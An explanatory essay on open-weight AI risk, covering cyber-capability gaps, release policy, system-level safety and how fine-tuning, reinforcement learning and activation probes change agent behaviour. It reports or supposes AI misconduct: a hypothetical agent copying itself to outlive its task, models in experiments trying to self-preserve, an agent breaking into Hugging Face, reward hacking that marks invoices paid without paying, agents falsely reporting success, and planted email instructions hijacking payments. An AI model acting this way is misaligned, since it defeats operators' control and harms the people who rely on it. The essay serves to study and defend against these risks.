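On AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework, in an unreleased model, Astra. If the gap stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between December 2026 and March 2027, counting from that announcement. AISI's results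 support this forecast only weakly, because they do not show whether open-weight developers can repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

In *The Defender's Window*, an August post on his personal blog, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that the next open-weight release seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* pointed out that the post linked to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. After Z.ai published the model's weights, Fasano and colleagues found that it could build a working cyberattack from start to finish without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Mythos Preview, only five months earlier.

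Nathan Lambert's published views shifted over the same period. In April, he argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the best open-weight models could not yet match closed ones as reliable general agents, but granted that an open-weight Mythos was a more serious worry than earlier, more hypothetical alarms. By 30 October, after a run of critical software flaws had come to light, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, though he still took the heavy load on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working.

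A capable model also helps the people who fix software. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. In July, dozens of technology companies signed a letter defending open weights, arguing in part that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

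Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, answered on 27 July that the opposite seemed at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop, make and distribute. This asymmetry is plausible, and it makes biology the more frightening case. But Amodei offers it as a worry that testing should settle, and the evidence is thinner than for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that models have outperformed PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks, but this does not show that a novice with a model can produce a pathogen in a laboratory.

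Another reply is that restraint comes too late. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners that nobody could still limit AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users. That is a good reason not to withhold a model no stronger than those already public, but it does not apply to a much stronger one.

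The five premises omit the condition that withholding a model helps only if nobody else releases an equivalent. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that within weeks of OpenAI testing gpt-oss and deciding that it added no substantial danger, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. Had OpenAI kept its model private, the public would soon have had others like it. How much any one release adds to what attackers already have is therefore a separate question from how dangerous the model is.

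### Agents that act against their operators

The danger described so far comes from people who want to do harm. Some AI safety researchers worry more about loss of control, in which an agent acts against the wishes of the person running it.

Suppose someone gives an open-weight agent a bank account and a week to earn as much money as it can, with no sandbox, log or spending limit. The agent concludes that it would earn more if it kept running after the week ended, so it rents a second server, copies the weights there and continues. If the agent had used a closed model, each copy would have needed the provider's machines for every turn of the loop, and the provider could have stopped them all by closing one account. With open weights, every copy can run independently. The server companies could still shut the copies down, but only one by one and only if they noticed them.

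No open-weight agent is known to have spread by copying itself to other servers. Bengio and colleagues report that models in controlled experiments have tried, under specific circumstances, to preserve themselves and copy themselves elsewhere. A large model would also find this difficult in practice. GLM-5.2 would have to move at least 368 gigabytes of weights and pay for another large server, though a smaller model could spread more easily.

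Much research on controlling AI assumes that the operator wants to keep control and takes basic precautions. Once the weights are public, some operators will take no precautions, through carelessness or on purpose. Some people in AI safety therefore oppose releasing the weights of any model that can copy itself and adapt to new surroundings without human help.

The best reply is that the known incidents involve closed models. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, and ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* describes an episode that unfolded over many weeks, with a couple of earlier cases. Anthropic has disclosed cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Such companies develop the most capable models first, so they would probably also be the first to have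 an agent that nobody can control. Stronger models that remain under control could then help contain weaker, uncontrolled ones.

This reply is persuasive for now, but it depends on the companies noticing such behaviour, telling others about it and staying well ahead of open-weight developers. A known company is also easier to investigate. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. If an anonymous operator lost control of an agent on a rented server, there might be no transcripts to examine and nobody to question.

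### Who gains from restriction

Restricting open weights would leave more power with the few companies that own the best closed models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing this the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's October 2026 article on the dispute. Seger also co-wrote Casper and colleagues' paper on the risks, so a person can hold both concerns. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and limited releases could strengthen a few companies and US agencies while diverting money and attention from repairing weak systems.

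Amodei responded to this objection on X in August, arguing that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules are and that open weights mostly shift power towards whoever owns the most chips. He would rather constrain the leading companies by law, and pointed to California's SB 53, which exempts smaller companies.

He is partly right about chips, as the cost of running GLM-5.2 shows. But many companies own enough chips to serve an open-weight model, and none can withdraw it from everyone. A law that restrains Anthropic would still leave its customers dependent on Anthropic and on the government that regulates it. In June 2026, a single government order led to every customer losing access to Fable 5. Withholding weights therefore has the drawback of concentrating control, even with good regulation.

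Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells closed models, and its critics say this explains its position. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, repeats a claim by an unnamed source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng accuses closed-model providers of lobbying to hamper their open-weight competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He added that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals.

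Other companies' conduct complicates the charge. OpenAI and Google sell closed models, yet both signed the July letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Companies can also release weights for competitive reasons. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told its board that publishing a small model would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new projects to raise money.

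Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its tests against someone else's. But it can't explain why AISI, a government body with no model to sell, reached similar conclusions about irreversibility, or why a Hugging Face researcher co-wrote Casper and colleagues' paper.

### How far the critics would go

None of these critics wants to end open releases altogether. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks to be mandatory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, but the tests would achieve little if the developer could release it anyway, so the proposal would probably keep some weights private. He also accepts that the testing would have to be global and include China.

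AISI includes keeping high-risk systems closed in its 2025 list of measures and considers it a strong defence against many risks, but does not recommend that developers withhold any particular model. It rates two other measures on the list among the most important: removing dangerous material from the training data, and giving auditors full access to a model before release. In its 2026 study, AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from models with dangerous capabilities.

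Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems in safeguarding open-weight models, such as how to make dangerous abilities hard to train back into a model. They want researchers to work on these problems so that open releases become safer. Bengio and colleagues also call for research. They acknowledge that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if they stayed closed.

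Brockman does not call for any limits on open-weight releases. He advises companies to use the months before open-weight models catch up to find and fix their own weaknesses, starting immediately.

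## The case for conditional release and safety outside the model

Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests leaves open what should happen to a model that fails. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, answers that access to each model should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Others put less weight on the release. Drawing on engineers' long study of accidents, they argue that an agent's safety depends on the accounts it can reach, the checks around it and the people who set these up, so testing the weights alone cannot show that the agent is safe.

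### Matching access to tested risk

Özcan and colleagues do not number their tiers or set the thresholds between them, but they describe four levels of access.

| Level | Who gets what | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Anyone can download the model | Most models |
| Verified download | Approved researchers can download it and must protect the files from leaks | Models above a safety threshold that offer a clear scientific benefit |
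| Use without the weights | Researchers and developers can experiment with the model but cannot copy its files | Risky models that outsiders can usefully study this way |
| No release | Nobody outside the developer gets access | Models too dangerous for any other level |

The joinery firm's small invoice model would stay in the top row. The second row is modelled on medicine, where UK Biobank, for instance, gives health data only to researchers who apply and accept security rules. Weights are harder to protect this way because a single leak gives everyone a working copy. In 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later.

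Government bodies such as AISI would develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields like chemical weapons and infrastructure. They could work with intelligence agencies on classified evidence and publish only the resulting guidance. Experts may still disagree about where a threshold belongs. In 2025 the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation both concluded that making a biological weapon with AI still took substantial expertise. But the National Academies focused on specialised tools for designing proteins and mentioned general models only briefly, while RAND warned that general models were fast approaching expert level. An assessor who relied on the National Academies would probably have set a looser threshold than one who relied on RAND.

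To publish a model's weights, a developer would need something like a safety case, a structured argument that links a precise claim to evidence. Suppose the claim is that someone with no hacking skill could not use the model to break into a company's network. Tests in which the agent refuses to attack would be weak evidence, because people who self-host a model can bypass even robust safeguards. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, noted this in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Testers would have to remove the refusals first and then try hard to make the attack work. OpenAI did roughly this before releasing gpt-oss, by fine-tuning the model for malicious tasks and measuring the result.

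In a shorter article for Transformer, Özcan and colleagues object to the standard that OpenAI then applied as a moving target, because it compared gpt-oss with models that were already available. If three developers in turn each publish a model 10% more capable than the best public one, each can truthfully say that it added little, yet the best public model ends up 33% more capable. A fixed threshold would prevent this gradual increase, but it could also block a model no stronger than those already public.

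Changes outside a model could strengthen the case for releasing its weights. For example, if companies that make DNA to order screened requests more rigorously, publishing a model with extensive biological knowledge would be less dangerous. Better ways of tracing copies, or safeguards that survive fine-tuning, might also justify releasing weights that a developer had kept back. Developers cannot withdraw weights once they are public, so an assessor who is unsure has good reason to start with less access and widen it later.

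### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai tried a staged release in August 2026. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

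In its model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". The company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company was surprised by how much better the model also became at exploiting them. A developer may therefore not know which tier its model belongs in until after training.

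The delay applied only to the weights, and the public could still use the model. DeepLearning.AI's article, published before the weights, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a pay-per-token service. Selected security partners used the model in controlled environments, and Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026), which uses Z.ai's Chinese name, reported on 27 August that people had already been trying Flash under the name Ox Alpha. By 2 September, users had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times, according to the Italian technology company noze.

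It is less clear what Z.ai changed before the release. According to IT之家, Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation. At the launch, Z.ai had described systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training goes with the downloaded weights. The model card gives scores for finding and exploiting software flaws, but no refusal rates and no account of changes made after 14 August. The extra two weeks may have made the weights harder to misuse, but Anthropic's researchers later got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques.

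According to Baptista and Chen, critics objected at the launch that such safeguards become harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model. Z.ai conceded on X that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the public weights. Its programme for verified users could therefore restrict the sensitive functions only until it released the weights on 28 August. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of such work.

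Z.ai attached one lasting condition, a security review that the largest hosting companies must undergo under its licence. Z.ai decides what the review covers, and the condition does not apply to anyone who runs the weights privately.

The delay is easier to defend as a head start for people who fix software. Before the launch, Z.ai had worked with Tsinghua University, Nankai University and several Chinese security companies to look for flaws in widely used programs. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 projects, more than 1,000 of medium or high risk. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. If maintainers fixed a flaw by 28 August, an attacker with a downloaded copy of the model could not exploit it on machines where the fix was installed. But the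 flaws average about nine per project, and two weeks is a short time to fix them all.

Z.ai's stages also differ from those of Özcan and colleagues in what determines when they end. Z.ai gave an approximate release date before finishing its assessments, and no outside body could have refused permission. Under a tiered system, the weights would have stayed private until the evidence was good enough, however long that took.

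### Safety as a property of the whole system

Even a well-tested model can do damage if someone connects it carelessly. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that current AI safety policy overlooks this. The paper's argument is about AI in general and applies to both open-weight and closed models.

Singhal starts from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard that defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Society's values determine how much risk is tolerable, and designers must plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The engineer Nancy Leveson adds that safety is a property of a whole system, never of one component. Security is a narrower idea, the enforcement of rules an owner has written.

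Singhal then compares these definitions with the safety frameworks that AI developers publish. Under these frameworks, the developer chooses which risks to count, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. Because the safeguards mostly keep the model within limits the developer set, Singhal classes them as security, which can contribute to safety but doesn't establish it. Locking up a gun makes it secure, but a society's safety from guns depends on the laws, training and norms that govern the people who have them.

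Developers also train their models to judge which requests to refuse. Singhal calls this judgement "a conscience on loan" because it comes from the people who wrote the training data, ranked the model's answers and drafted its guiding principles. The model can refuse misuse that it recognises, but it has only the text it is given and cannot independently check why the operator deployed it or what other programs will do with its output. The fallacy in Singhal's title is the belief that a system is safe because its most visible component has a conscience.

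The joinery firm could lose money this way even if no criminal is involved. Suppose the agent pays the timber merchant's £1,840, but the bank's confirmation arrives late and the harness records an error. The model reads the error and, sensibly, calls the payment tool again. Each payment is under the £2,000 limit and goes to the right account, so the harness approves both, and the merchant receives £3,680. A model with better values would do the same. A payment tool that rejected repeated invoice numbers would prevent the loss.

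Suppose the criminal's hidden line works and the money goes to the new account. The firm could report that the model had failed and look for a better one. Singhal wants incident reports to record who made which decisions, as well as what the model did. The owner decided to let one agent both read strangers' emails and make payments. Whoever configured the harness left out the telephone check for new accounts. The developer released a model that sometimes obeys instructions in emails, and may or may not have warned its users.

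Singhal would hold each of these people and organisations responsible according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. By that test the owner bears much of the responsibility, because fraudsters were sending bookkeepers false changes of bank details long before AI agents existed, and the owner could have required the telephone call. The developer still bears some, particularly if it knew of the weakness and didn't disclose it. This differs from the simpler view that whoever grants the permissions is responsible for everything.

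Another reason for the firm not to rely on the model's judgement is that all copies of a model share its defects. A hidden line that fools the joinery firm's agent will probably fool every other firm's agent that uses the same weights. But payment rules differ between firms, so the criminal would have to get past them one firm at a time.

Singhal also recommends studying AI systems in small, bounded settings before using them more widely. Singhal is writing about national research programmes, but the joinery firm could do something similar. Its agent might only sort invoices for the first month, then prepare payments for the bookkeeper to send, and later pay known suppliers by itself.

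Singhal accepts that developers' frameworks already assess how people will deploy a model and assign responsibility inside the company, and that safeguards in the model are necessary, but replies that the developer still decides which risks everyone else must tolerate. Singhal also leaves open how well the frameworks work in practice, so the claim is more modest than the title suggests. The most convincing part of the argument is the older engineering point that a safe component does not make a safe system. The idea of a borrowed conscience helps to settle who is to blame but does less to prevent accidents, since the joinery firm needs its telephone check wherever the model's judgement came from.

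### Developers who ignore the tiers

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that a tiered system binds only the developers who accept it, and they give examples. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as a closed model with extra protections, because it might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 had scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less risky than Opus 4, but the public had no common test for comparing them. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework.

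Özcan and colleagues reply that voluntary tiers are a first step. Formal international standards take years, so they want the safety institutes to agree on shared tests now and governments to make some of them binding later. Z.ai's delay gives this hope a little support. Its announcement echoed the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited-access programme for Mythos, and Wagner took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers' handling of open-weight risks was becoming more sophisticated. A practice can evidently spread between competitors without a treaty. But Z.ai controlled its short pause from start to finish, and a developer can copy that without accepting that anyone else may stop a release.

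They also expect some dangerous models to become public despite the tiers, so they want national agencies to track AI-enabled attacks, rehearse their responses and tighten control of laboratory equipment and materials. These measures would help against a model from any developer, even a developer unaware of the tiers.

### Operators who mean harm

The system view has the opposite weakness, because it works best when the operator wants the agent to behave safely. A criminal who runs an agent is its operator and will grant it every permission it can use.

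Singhal would answer that the criminal's agent is part of a larger system. To steal the £1,840, it has to get past the joinery firm's telephone check and perhaps the bank's own controls. These checks work without the criminal's consent, whichever model wrote the email. This is a good answer where the victims are well prepared, but many are not. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, warns that many organisations are not addressing the risks of the open-weight models they adopt. Companies that neglect their own agents are unlikely to be prepared for an attack by a criminal's agent.

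Singhal also wants governments to act earlier, through rules on training data and national licensing of large training runs, which officials can detect by the computing power they use. Those rules would cover developers but not a criminal who downloads a finished model, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Anyone who considers the whole system therefore still has to decide which weights should be public. The comparison with guns supports this, because many countries' gun laws also restrict which weapons people may buy.

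Liability would be difficult to apply as well. Singhal proposes that a developer with closed practices, mainly in how it collects data and trains the model, should have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm. Z.ai has not disclosed the data it used to train GLM-5.3, so it would probably count as closed even though anyone can download the weights. It would then have to account for copies it cannot see, including some that other people have retrained.

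## What changing the weights does to an agent's behaviour

An operator can retrain a downloaded model and test the new version before using it. This could make an agent easier to control if the operator trains it to follow the firm's procedures or to ask before taking a risky step. But training can also change behaviour unintentionally, which could make the agent harder to control.

### Teaching a model to use tools

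Builders usually start with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate recordings of an agent at work. Each recording, called a trajectory, contains the task, the agent's actions and their results. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on 78,000 trajectories from agents that work in a terminal, the text window where people type commands to a computer. In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning and then one command.

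The joinery firm could record a stronger model as it handles old invoices. In one trajectory, the timber merchant's email arrives, and the agent looks up the merchant's account, calls the payment tool and reads the bank's confirmation. The training software goes through the recording and checks how probable the model found each token that the recorded agent wrote. It then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

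loss = −Σ log p(token | everything before it)

The sum covers only the agent's own tokens. The email and the bank's confirmation are context, but the software does not train the model to write them, because in real use they come from outside.

Training by imitation alone does not expose a model to the consequences of its own mistakes. Many builders therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and a program checks the results. *ReTerm* (2026) used both methods on Qwen3.5-9B, with 6,000 trajectories for imitation and 4,000 tasks for reinforcement learning.

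*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete recipe for reinforcement learning on terminal tasks, including the data, code and trained models. Each of the 13,565 tasks consists of instructions, a sandbox with the necessary files, and a test program. The model attempts each task 32 times, with up to 64 tool calls per attempt, and only the final result earns a reward. Training then makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely. If 8 of the 32 attempts pass and each pass scores 1, the average is 0.25, so in the simplest version each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 32 fail, no attempt is better than another, so the software skips the task.

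The table shows the share of tasks the models completed on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult terminal tasks, before and after this training.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.6% | 43.9% |

The gain for the largest model is too small to distinguish from chance. *SETA* (2026) reports a similar pattern on an earlier version of the test, where reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B from 3.6% to 12% but DeepSeek-V4-Flash only from 40% to 43%. An operator with a small model therefore has more to gain from training than one with a strong model, though the 9B model still failed seven tasks in ten. Its improvement carried over to three other harnesses, where it gained at least eight points, and to a test of software repairs, where its score rose from 46.2% to 55.3%.

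The training took one to two days on eight servers with Nvidia H100 processors. Ivison and colleagues estimate that renting the sandboxes for one run of the 9B model would add about $3,150. Runs often collapsed after about 300 rounds. Supervised training on existing trajectories lowered Qwen3.5's score by as much as 10 points, although the same data helped the older Qwen3-8B.

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, which may not be what the builder wanted. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review their tasks, and it flagged 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce the correct solution. Repairing the tasks raised the 9B model's score on an easier version of the benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%. Similarly, if the joinery firm's test checked only that invoices were marked as paid, the model could learn to mark them without paying.

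A check can also cover how the agent works, for example whether it looked up the account number before it paid. *AgentLTL* (2026) rewarded a model for following required procedures as well as for correct answers. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose by 43.8 percentage points and compliance by 21.3. But the compliance score reached only 0.770 out of 1 during training, so a firm that trained its agent this way would still want the harness to check the account number every time.

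### Low-rank adaptation

agentscope-ai's *CoPaw Flash 4B Q8 0*, a download page, documents a family of small agent models with about 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, since renamed QwenPaw-Flash. The AgentScope team fine-tuned them from Qwen3.5 on trajectories from its own agent software, to make them better at running commands, searching the web and remembering users' preferences. The team reports results comparable to those of leading models, but on a benchmark it designed for that same software, so the comparison says little about how CoPaw-Flash-9B would do in another harness.

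Retraining all the weights of a 9-billion-parameter model takes much more memory than running it, because the software has to store several extra numbers for each weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and learning a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, a grid of numbers with m rows and n columns. B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where the rank r is a small number the builder chooses, often 16. Multiplying B by A gives a grid the same size as W, but training changes only the numbers in B and A.

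The dimensions of CoPaw-Flash-9B show how much this saves, though the download page does not mention that its makers used LoRA. One matrix in each layer turns 4,096 numbers into 12,288. At rank 16, the count is:

| Part | Size | Numbers to train |
|---|---|---|
| W, for full fine-tuning | 12,288 × 4,096 | 50,331,648 |
| B | 12,288 × 16 | 196,608 |
| A | 16 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
| B and A together | | 262,144 |

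For this matrix, LoRA trains about 0.5% as many numbers as full fine-tuning. Adapting the same matrix in all 32 layers takes about 8.4 million numbers, which fit in a 17-megabyte file, whereas the whole model takes up about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits a weight. LoRA is less flexible, since a rank-16 correction can change the matrix in only 16 independent directions, but 16 are often enough.

The small file, called an adapter, also lets the operator undo the change. The joinery firm could load an adapter for invoices and remove it if the agent began to misbehave, which would restore the original model exactly.

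### Training an agent to ask first

Open-weight models tend to act when they should first find out more. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested 19 of them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave something out. For example, one user asks to free as much disk space as possible without saying which files matter. All 19 models showed what Plaut calls a "bias for action", typically acting at the first opportunity.

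Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, trained a model to decide when to ask. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and at the same moment the human either trusts it or checks. The human can correct or stop the action only when the agent asks and the human checks. Both receive the same reward:

reward = −λ × (unsafe action) − c₁ × (agent asked) − c₂ × (human checked)

Each bracket equals 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. λ is the cost of an unsafe action, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of asking and checking. If the human always checks when asked and always catches the error, the agent should ask whenever the probability of an unsafe action is greater than (c₁ + c₂) ÷ λ. Suppose a wrong payment would cost the joinery firm £1,840, and the question and the owner's check each cost £2 of the owner's time. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of error is above about 0.2%.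 For a mistaken £20 payment for a box of screws, the threshold is 20%.

Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting alone cannot make the human worse off. This is true by definition when the agent and the human have the same reward. The proof extends to some cases with different rewards, if the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. However, the guarantee depends on what the reward covers, because an agent has no reason to ask about a harm that its reward leaves out.

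The main experiment used structured scenarios made from the 144 ToolEmu tasks, 114 for training and 30 for testing. In one scenario, a user wants guests to have access to a smart lock, and the agent has to establish which guests and for how long. Two rank-16 adapters were trained for Qwen3-30B, one for the agent and one for the human's role. Over ten runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, though in the worst run it asked at 19.3% of the safe steps.

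These figures are impressive for a controlled setting, but a language model played the human, so they don't reflect the boredom a person might feel after approving fifty payments. The researchers had also labelled the risky steps in advance and assigned a penalty to each, while a real inbox has no such labels. And because the human could intervene only when the agent asked, the setup offers no protection against an agent that fails to ask, perhaps because a criminal has hijacked it.

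An operator who has made an agent more cautious may later retrain it to get more work done. Plaut tested whether the caution lasts by training four open-weight models first for safety and then for helpfulness, using pairs of better and worse trajectories. On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after the second stage, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. Plaut had expected most of it to disappear. The training method may partly explain the result, because in the second stage it discouraged large changes from the safety-trained model.

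In all of Plaut's training arrangements, the safer models were less helpful, and training for safety and helpfulness at once only produced another compromise between them. Yet the data included trajectories that scored well on both, often because the agent had gathered information and then given the user clear options.

### Reading the model's internal state

An operator with the weights can also watch the calculations inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations. A probe is a small program that turns those numbers into a warning score. The simplest kind calculates

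score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w gives a weight to each number in it, and b is a constant. To build one, the operator runs the model on examples labelled as safe or unsafe and finds the values of w and b that best separate them. The provider of a closed model can do this too, and OpenAI has, but its customers normally see only the output.

Probes can find problems that are hard to see in an agent's messages. An agent might open a supplier's file, change the account number and pay an invoice. Each step is routine, but together they could send the money to a thief. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that guard models, which screen messages for harmful content, miss this kind of risk in their verdicts even though probes can detect it in internal activations. Probes in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) detected mistaken tool calls, including types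 absent from their training data. *MCAIR* (2026) describes a detector for agents that report success after a failed run, and a way to correct the report before the user relies on it.

An operator can run such a monitor while the agent works. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) presents one built into SGLang, a program for serving models, to flag users who direct an agent to carry out cyberattacks. The paper leaves open whether a model could deliberately evade the monitor.

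It can be unclear what a probe has detected. According to *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), an agent's activations show whether it has been exposed to planted instructions, but a model may register the danger and still make the unsafe tool call. A probe in the joinery firm's agent might also flag every fraudulent email, including those the agent was going to ignore. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) cites a paper with three negative results; according to that paper's title, such probes "read the situation, not the action". The accuracy of deception probes also varies with the setting and the type of lie, as *AgentDecept* (2026) notes. A probe's warning is therefore a good reason to hold a payment for the owner to review, but the other checks are still needed when the probe flags nothing.

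A probe can keep working after fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning changes the model that the probe reads. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built probes for eight open-weight chat models, fine-tuned the models on harmless data to make 138 new versions, and applied the old probes unchanged. Using activations from the end of the user's request, the probes still scored harmful requests above harmless ones in at least 99.8% of comparisons.

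That figure overstates how well the probes work, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and differed partly in style. On harmful requests from collections the probes had not seen, they flagged only 27% to 51%, even in the original models. An operator can probably keep using a probe after fine-tuning, but should first check that it works on the requests the agent receives.

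### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Many of the models whose probes kept working nevertheless complied with far more harmful requests than before. In 84 of the 138 versions, the compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After LoRA training on 1,600 ordinary instruction-following examples, none of which encouraged crime, it complied with between 34% and 59%, depending on the data and the random starting point of the training.

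Fine-tuning on general instructions often weakened refusals, whereas mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left them intact. Results also varied by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated each training run three times, the results for the same model and data differed by as much as 26 points. An operator therefore cannot rely on somebody else's test of a similar fine-tune.

Studies of agents suggest that training on invoices may be less safe than training on mathematics, though both are narrow tasks. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained three open-weight models on harmless web tasks, then tested them on both ordinary and harmful ones. The table shows the results before and after training.

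| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training, but only Llama refused fewer. The other two had hardly ever refused before training, so much of the increase probably came from greater skill at using websites, which an agent needs to spread misinformation on them. The test also had only 63 harmful tasks. On a separate set of programming tasks, however, refusals fell in all three models, including from 15.2% to 2.6% in Llama.

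Closed models can also refuse less often after customers fine-tune them through the provider's service. Training on programming tasks cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate from 19.9% to 3.2%, but GPT-4o mini's only from 40.1% to 37.0%.

The first few words of a response seem to determine whether a model refuses. Before training, every refusal that Llama gave on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". Agent training teaches a model to begin with an action instead. Cao and colleagues found a matching change inside their chat models. The probe's signal was still strong at the end of the request but weakened just before the answer began. The models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but that distinction led to a refusal less often. This may be why agent training can do damage that training on mathematics problems mostly did not.

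Reinforcement learning can make an agent less safe in ways that a test using only ordinary harmful requests would miss. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions by searching. The models still refused harmful requests about as often as before when asked in the normal way. But when a simple prompt led them to search before they could refuse, the safety of their search queries fell by up to 69.6% compared with the original models. The training had rewarded searches that closely matched the question, whatever it was.

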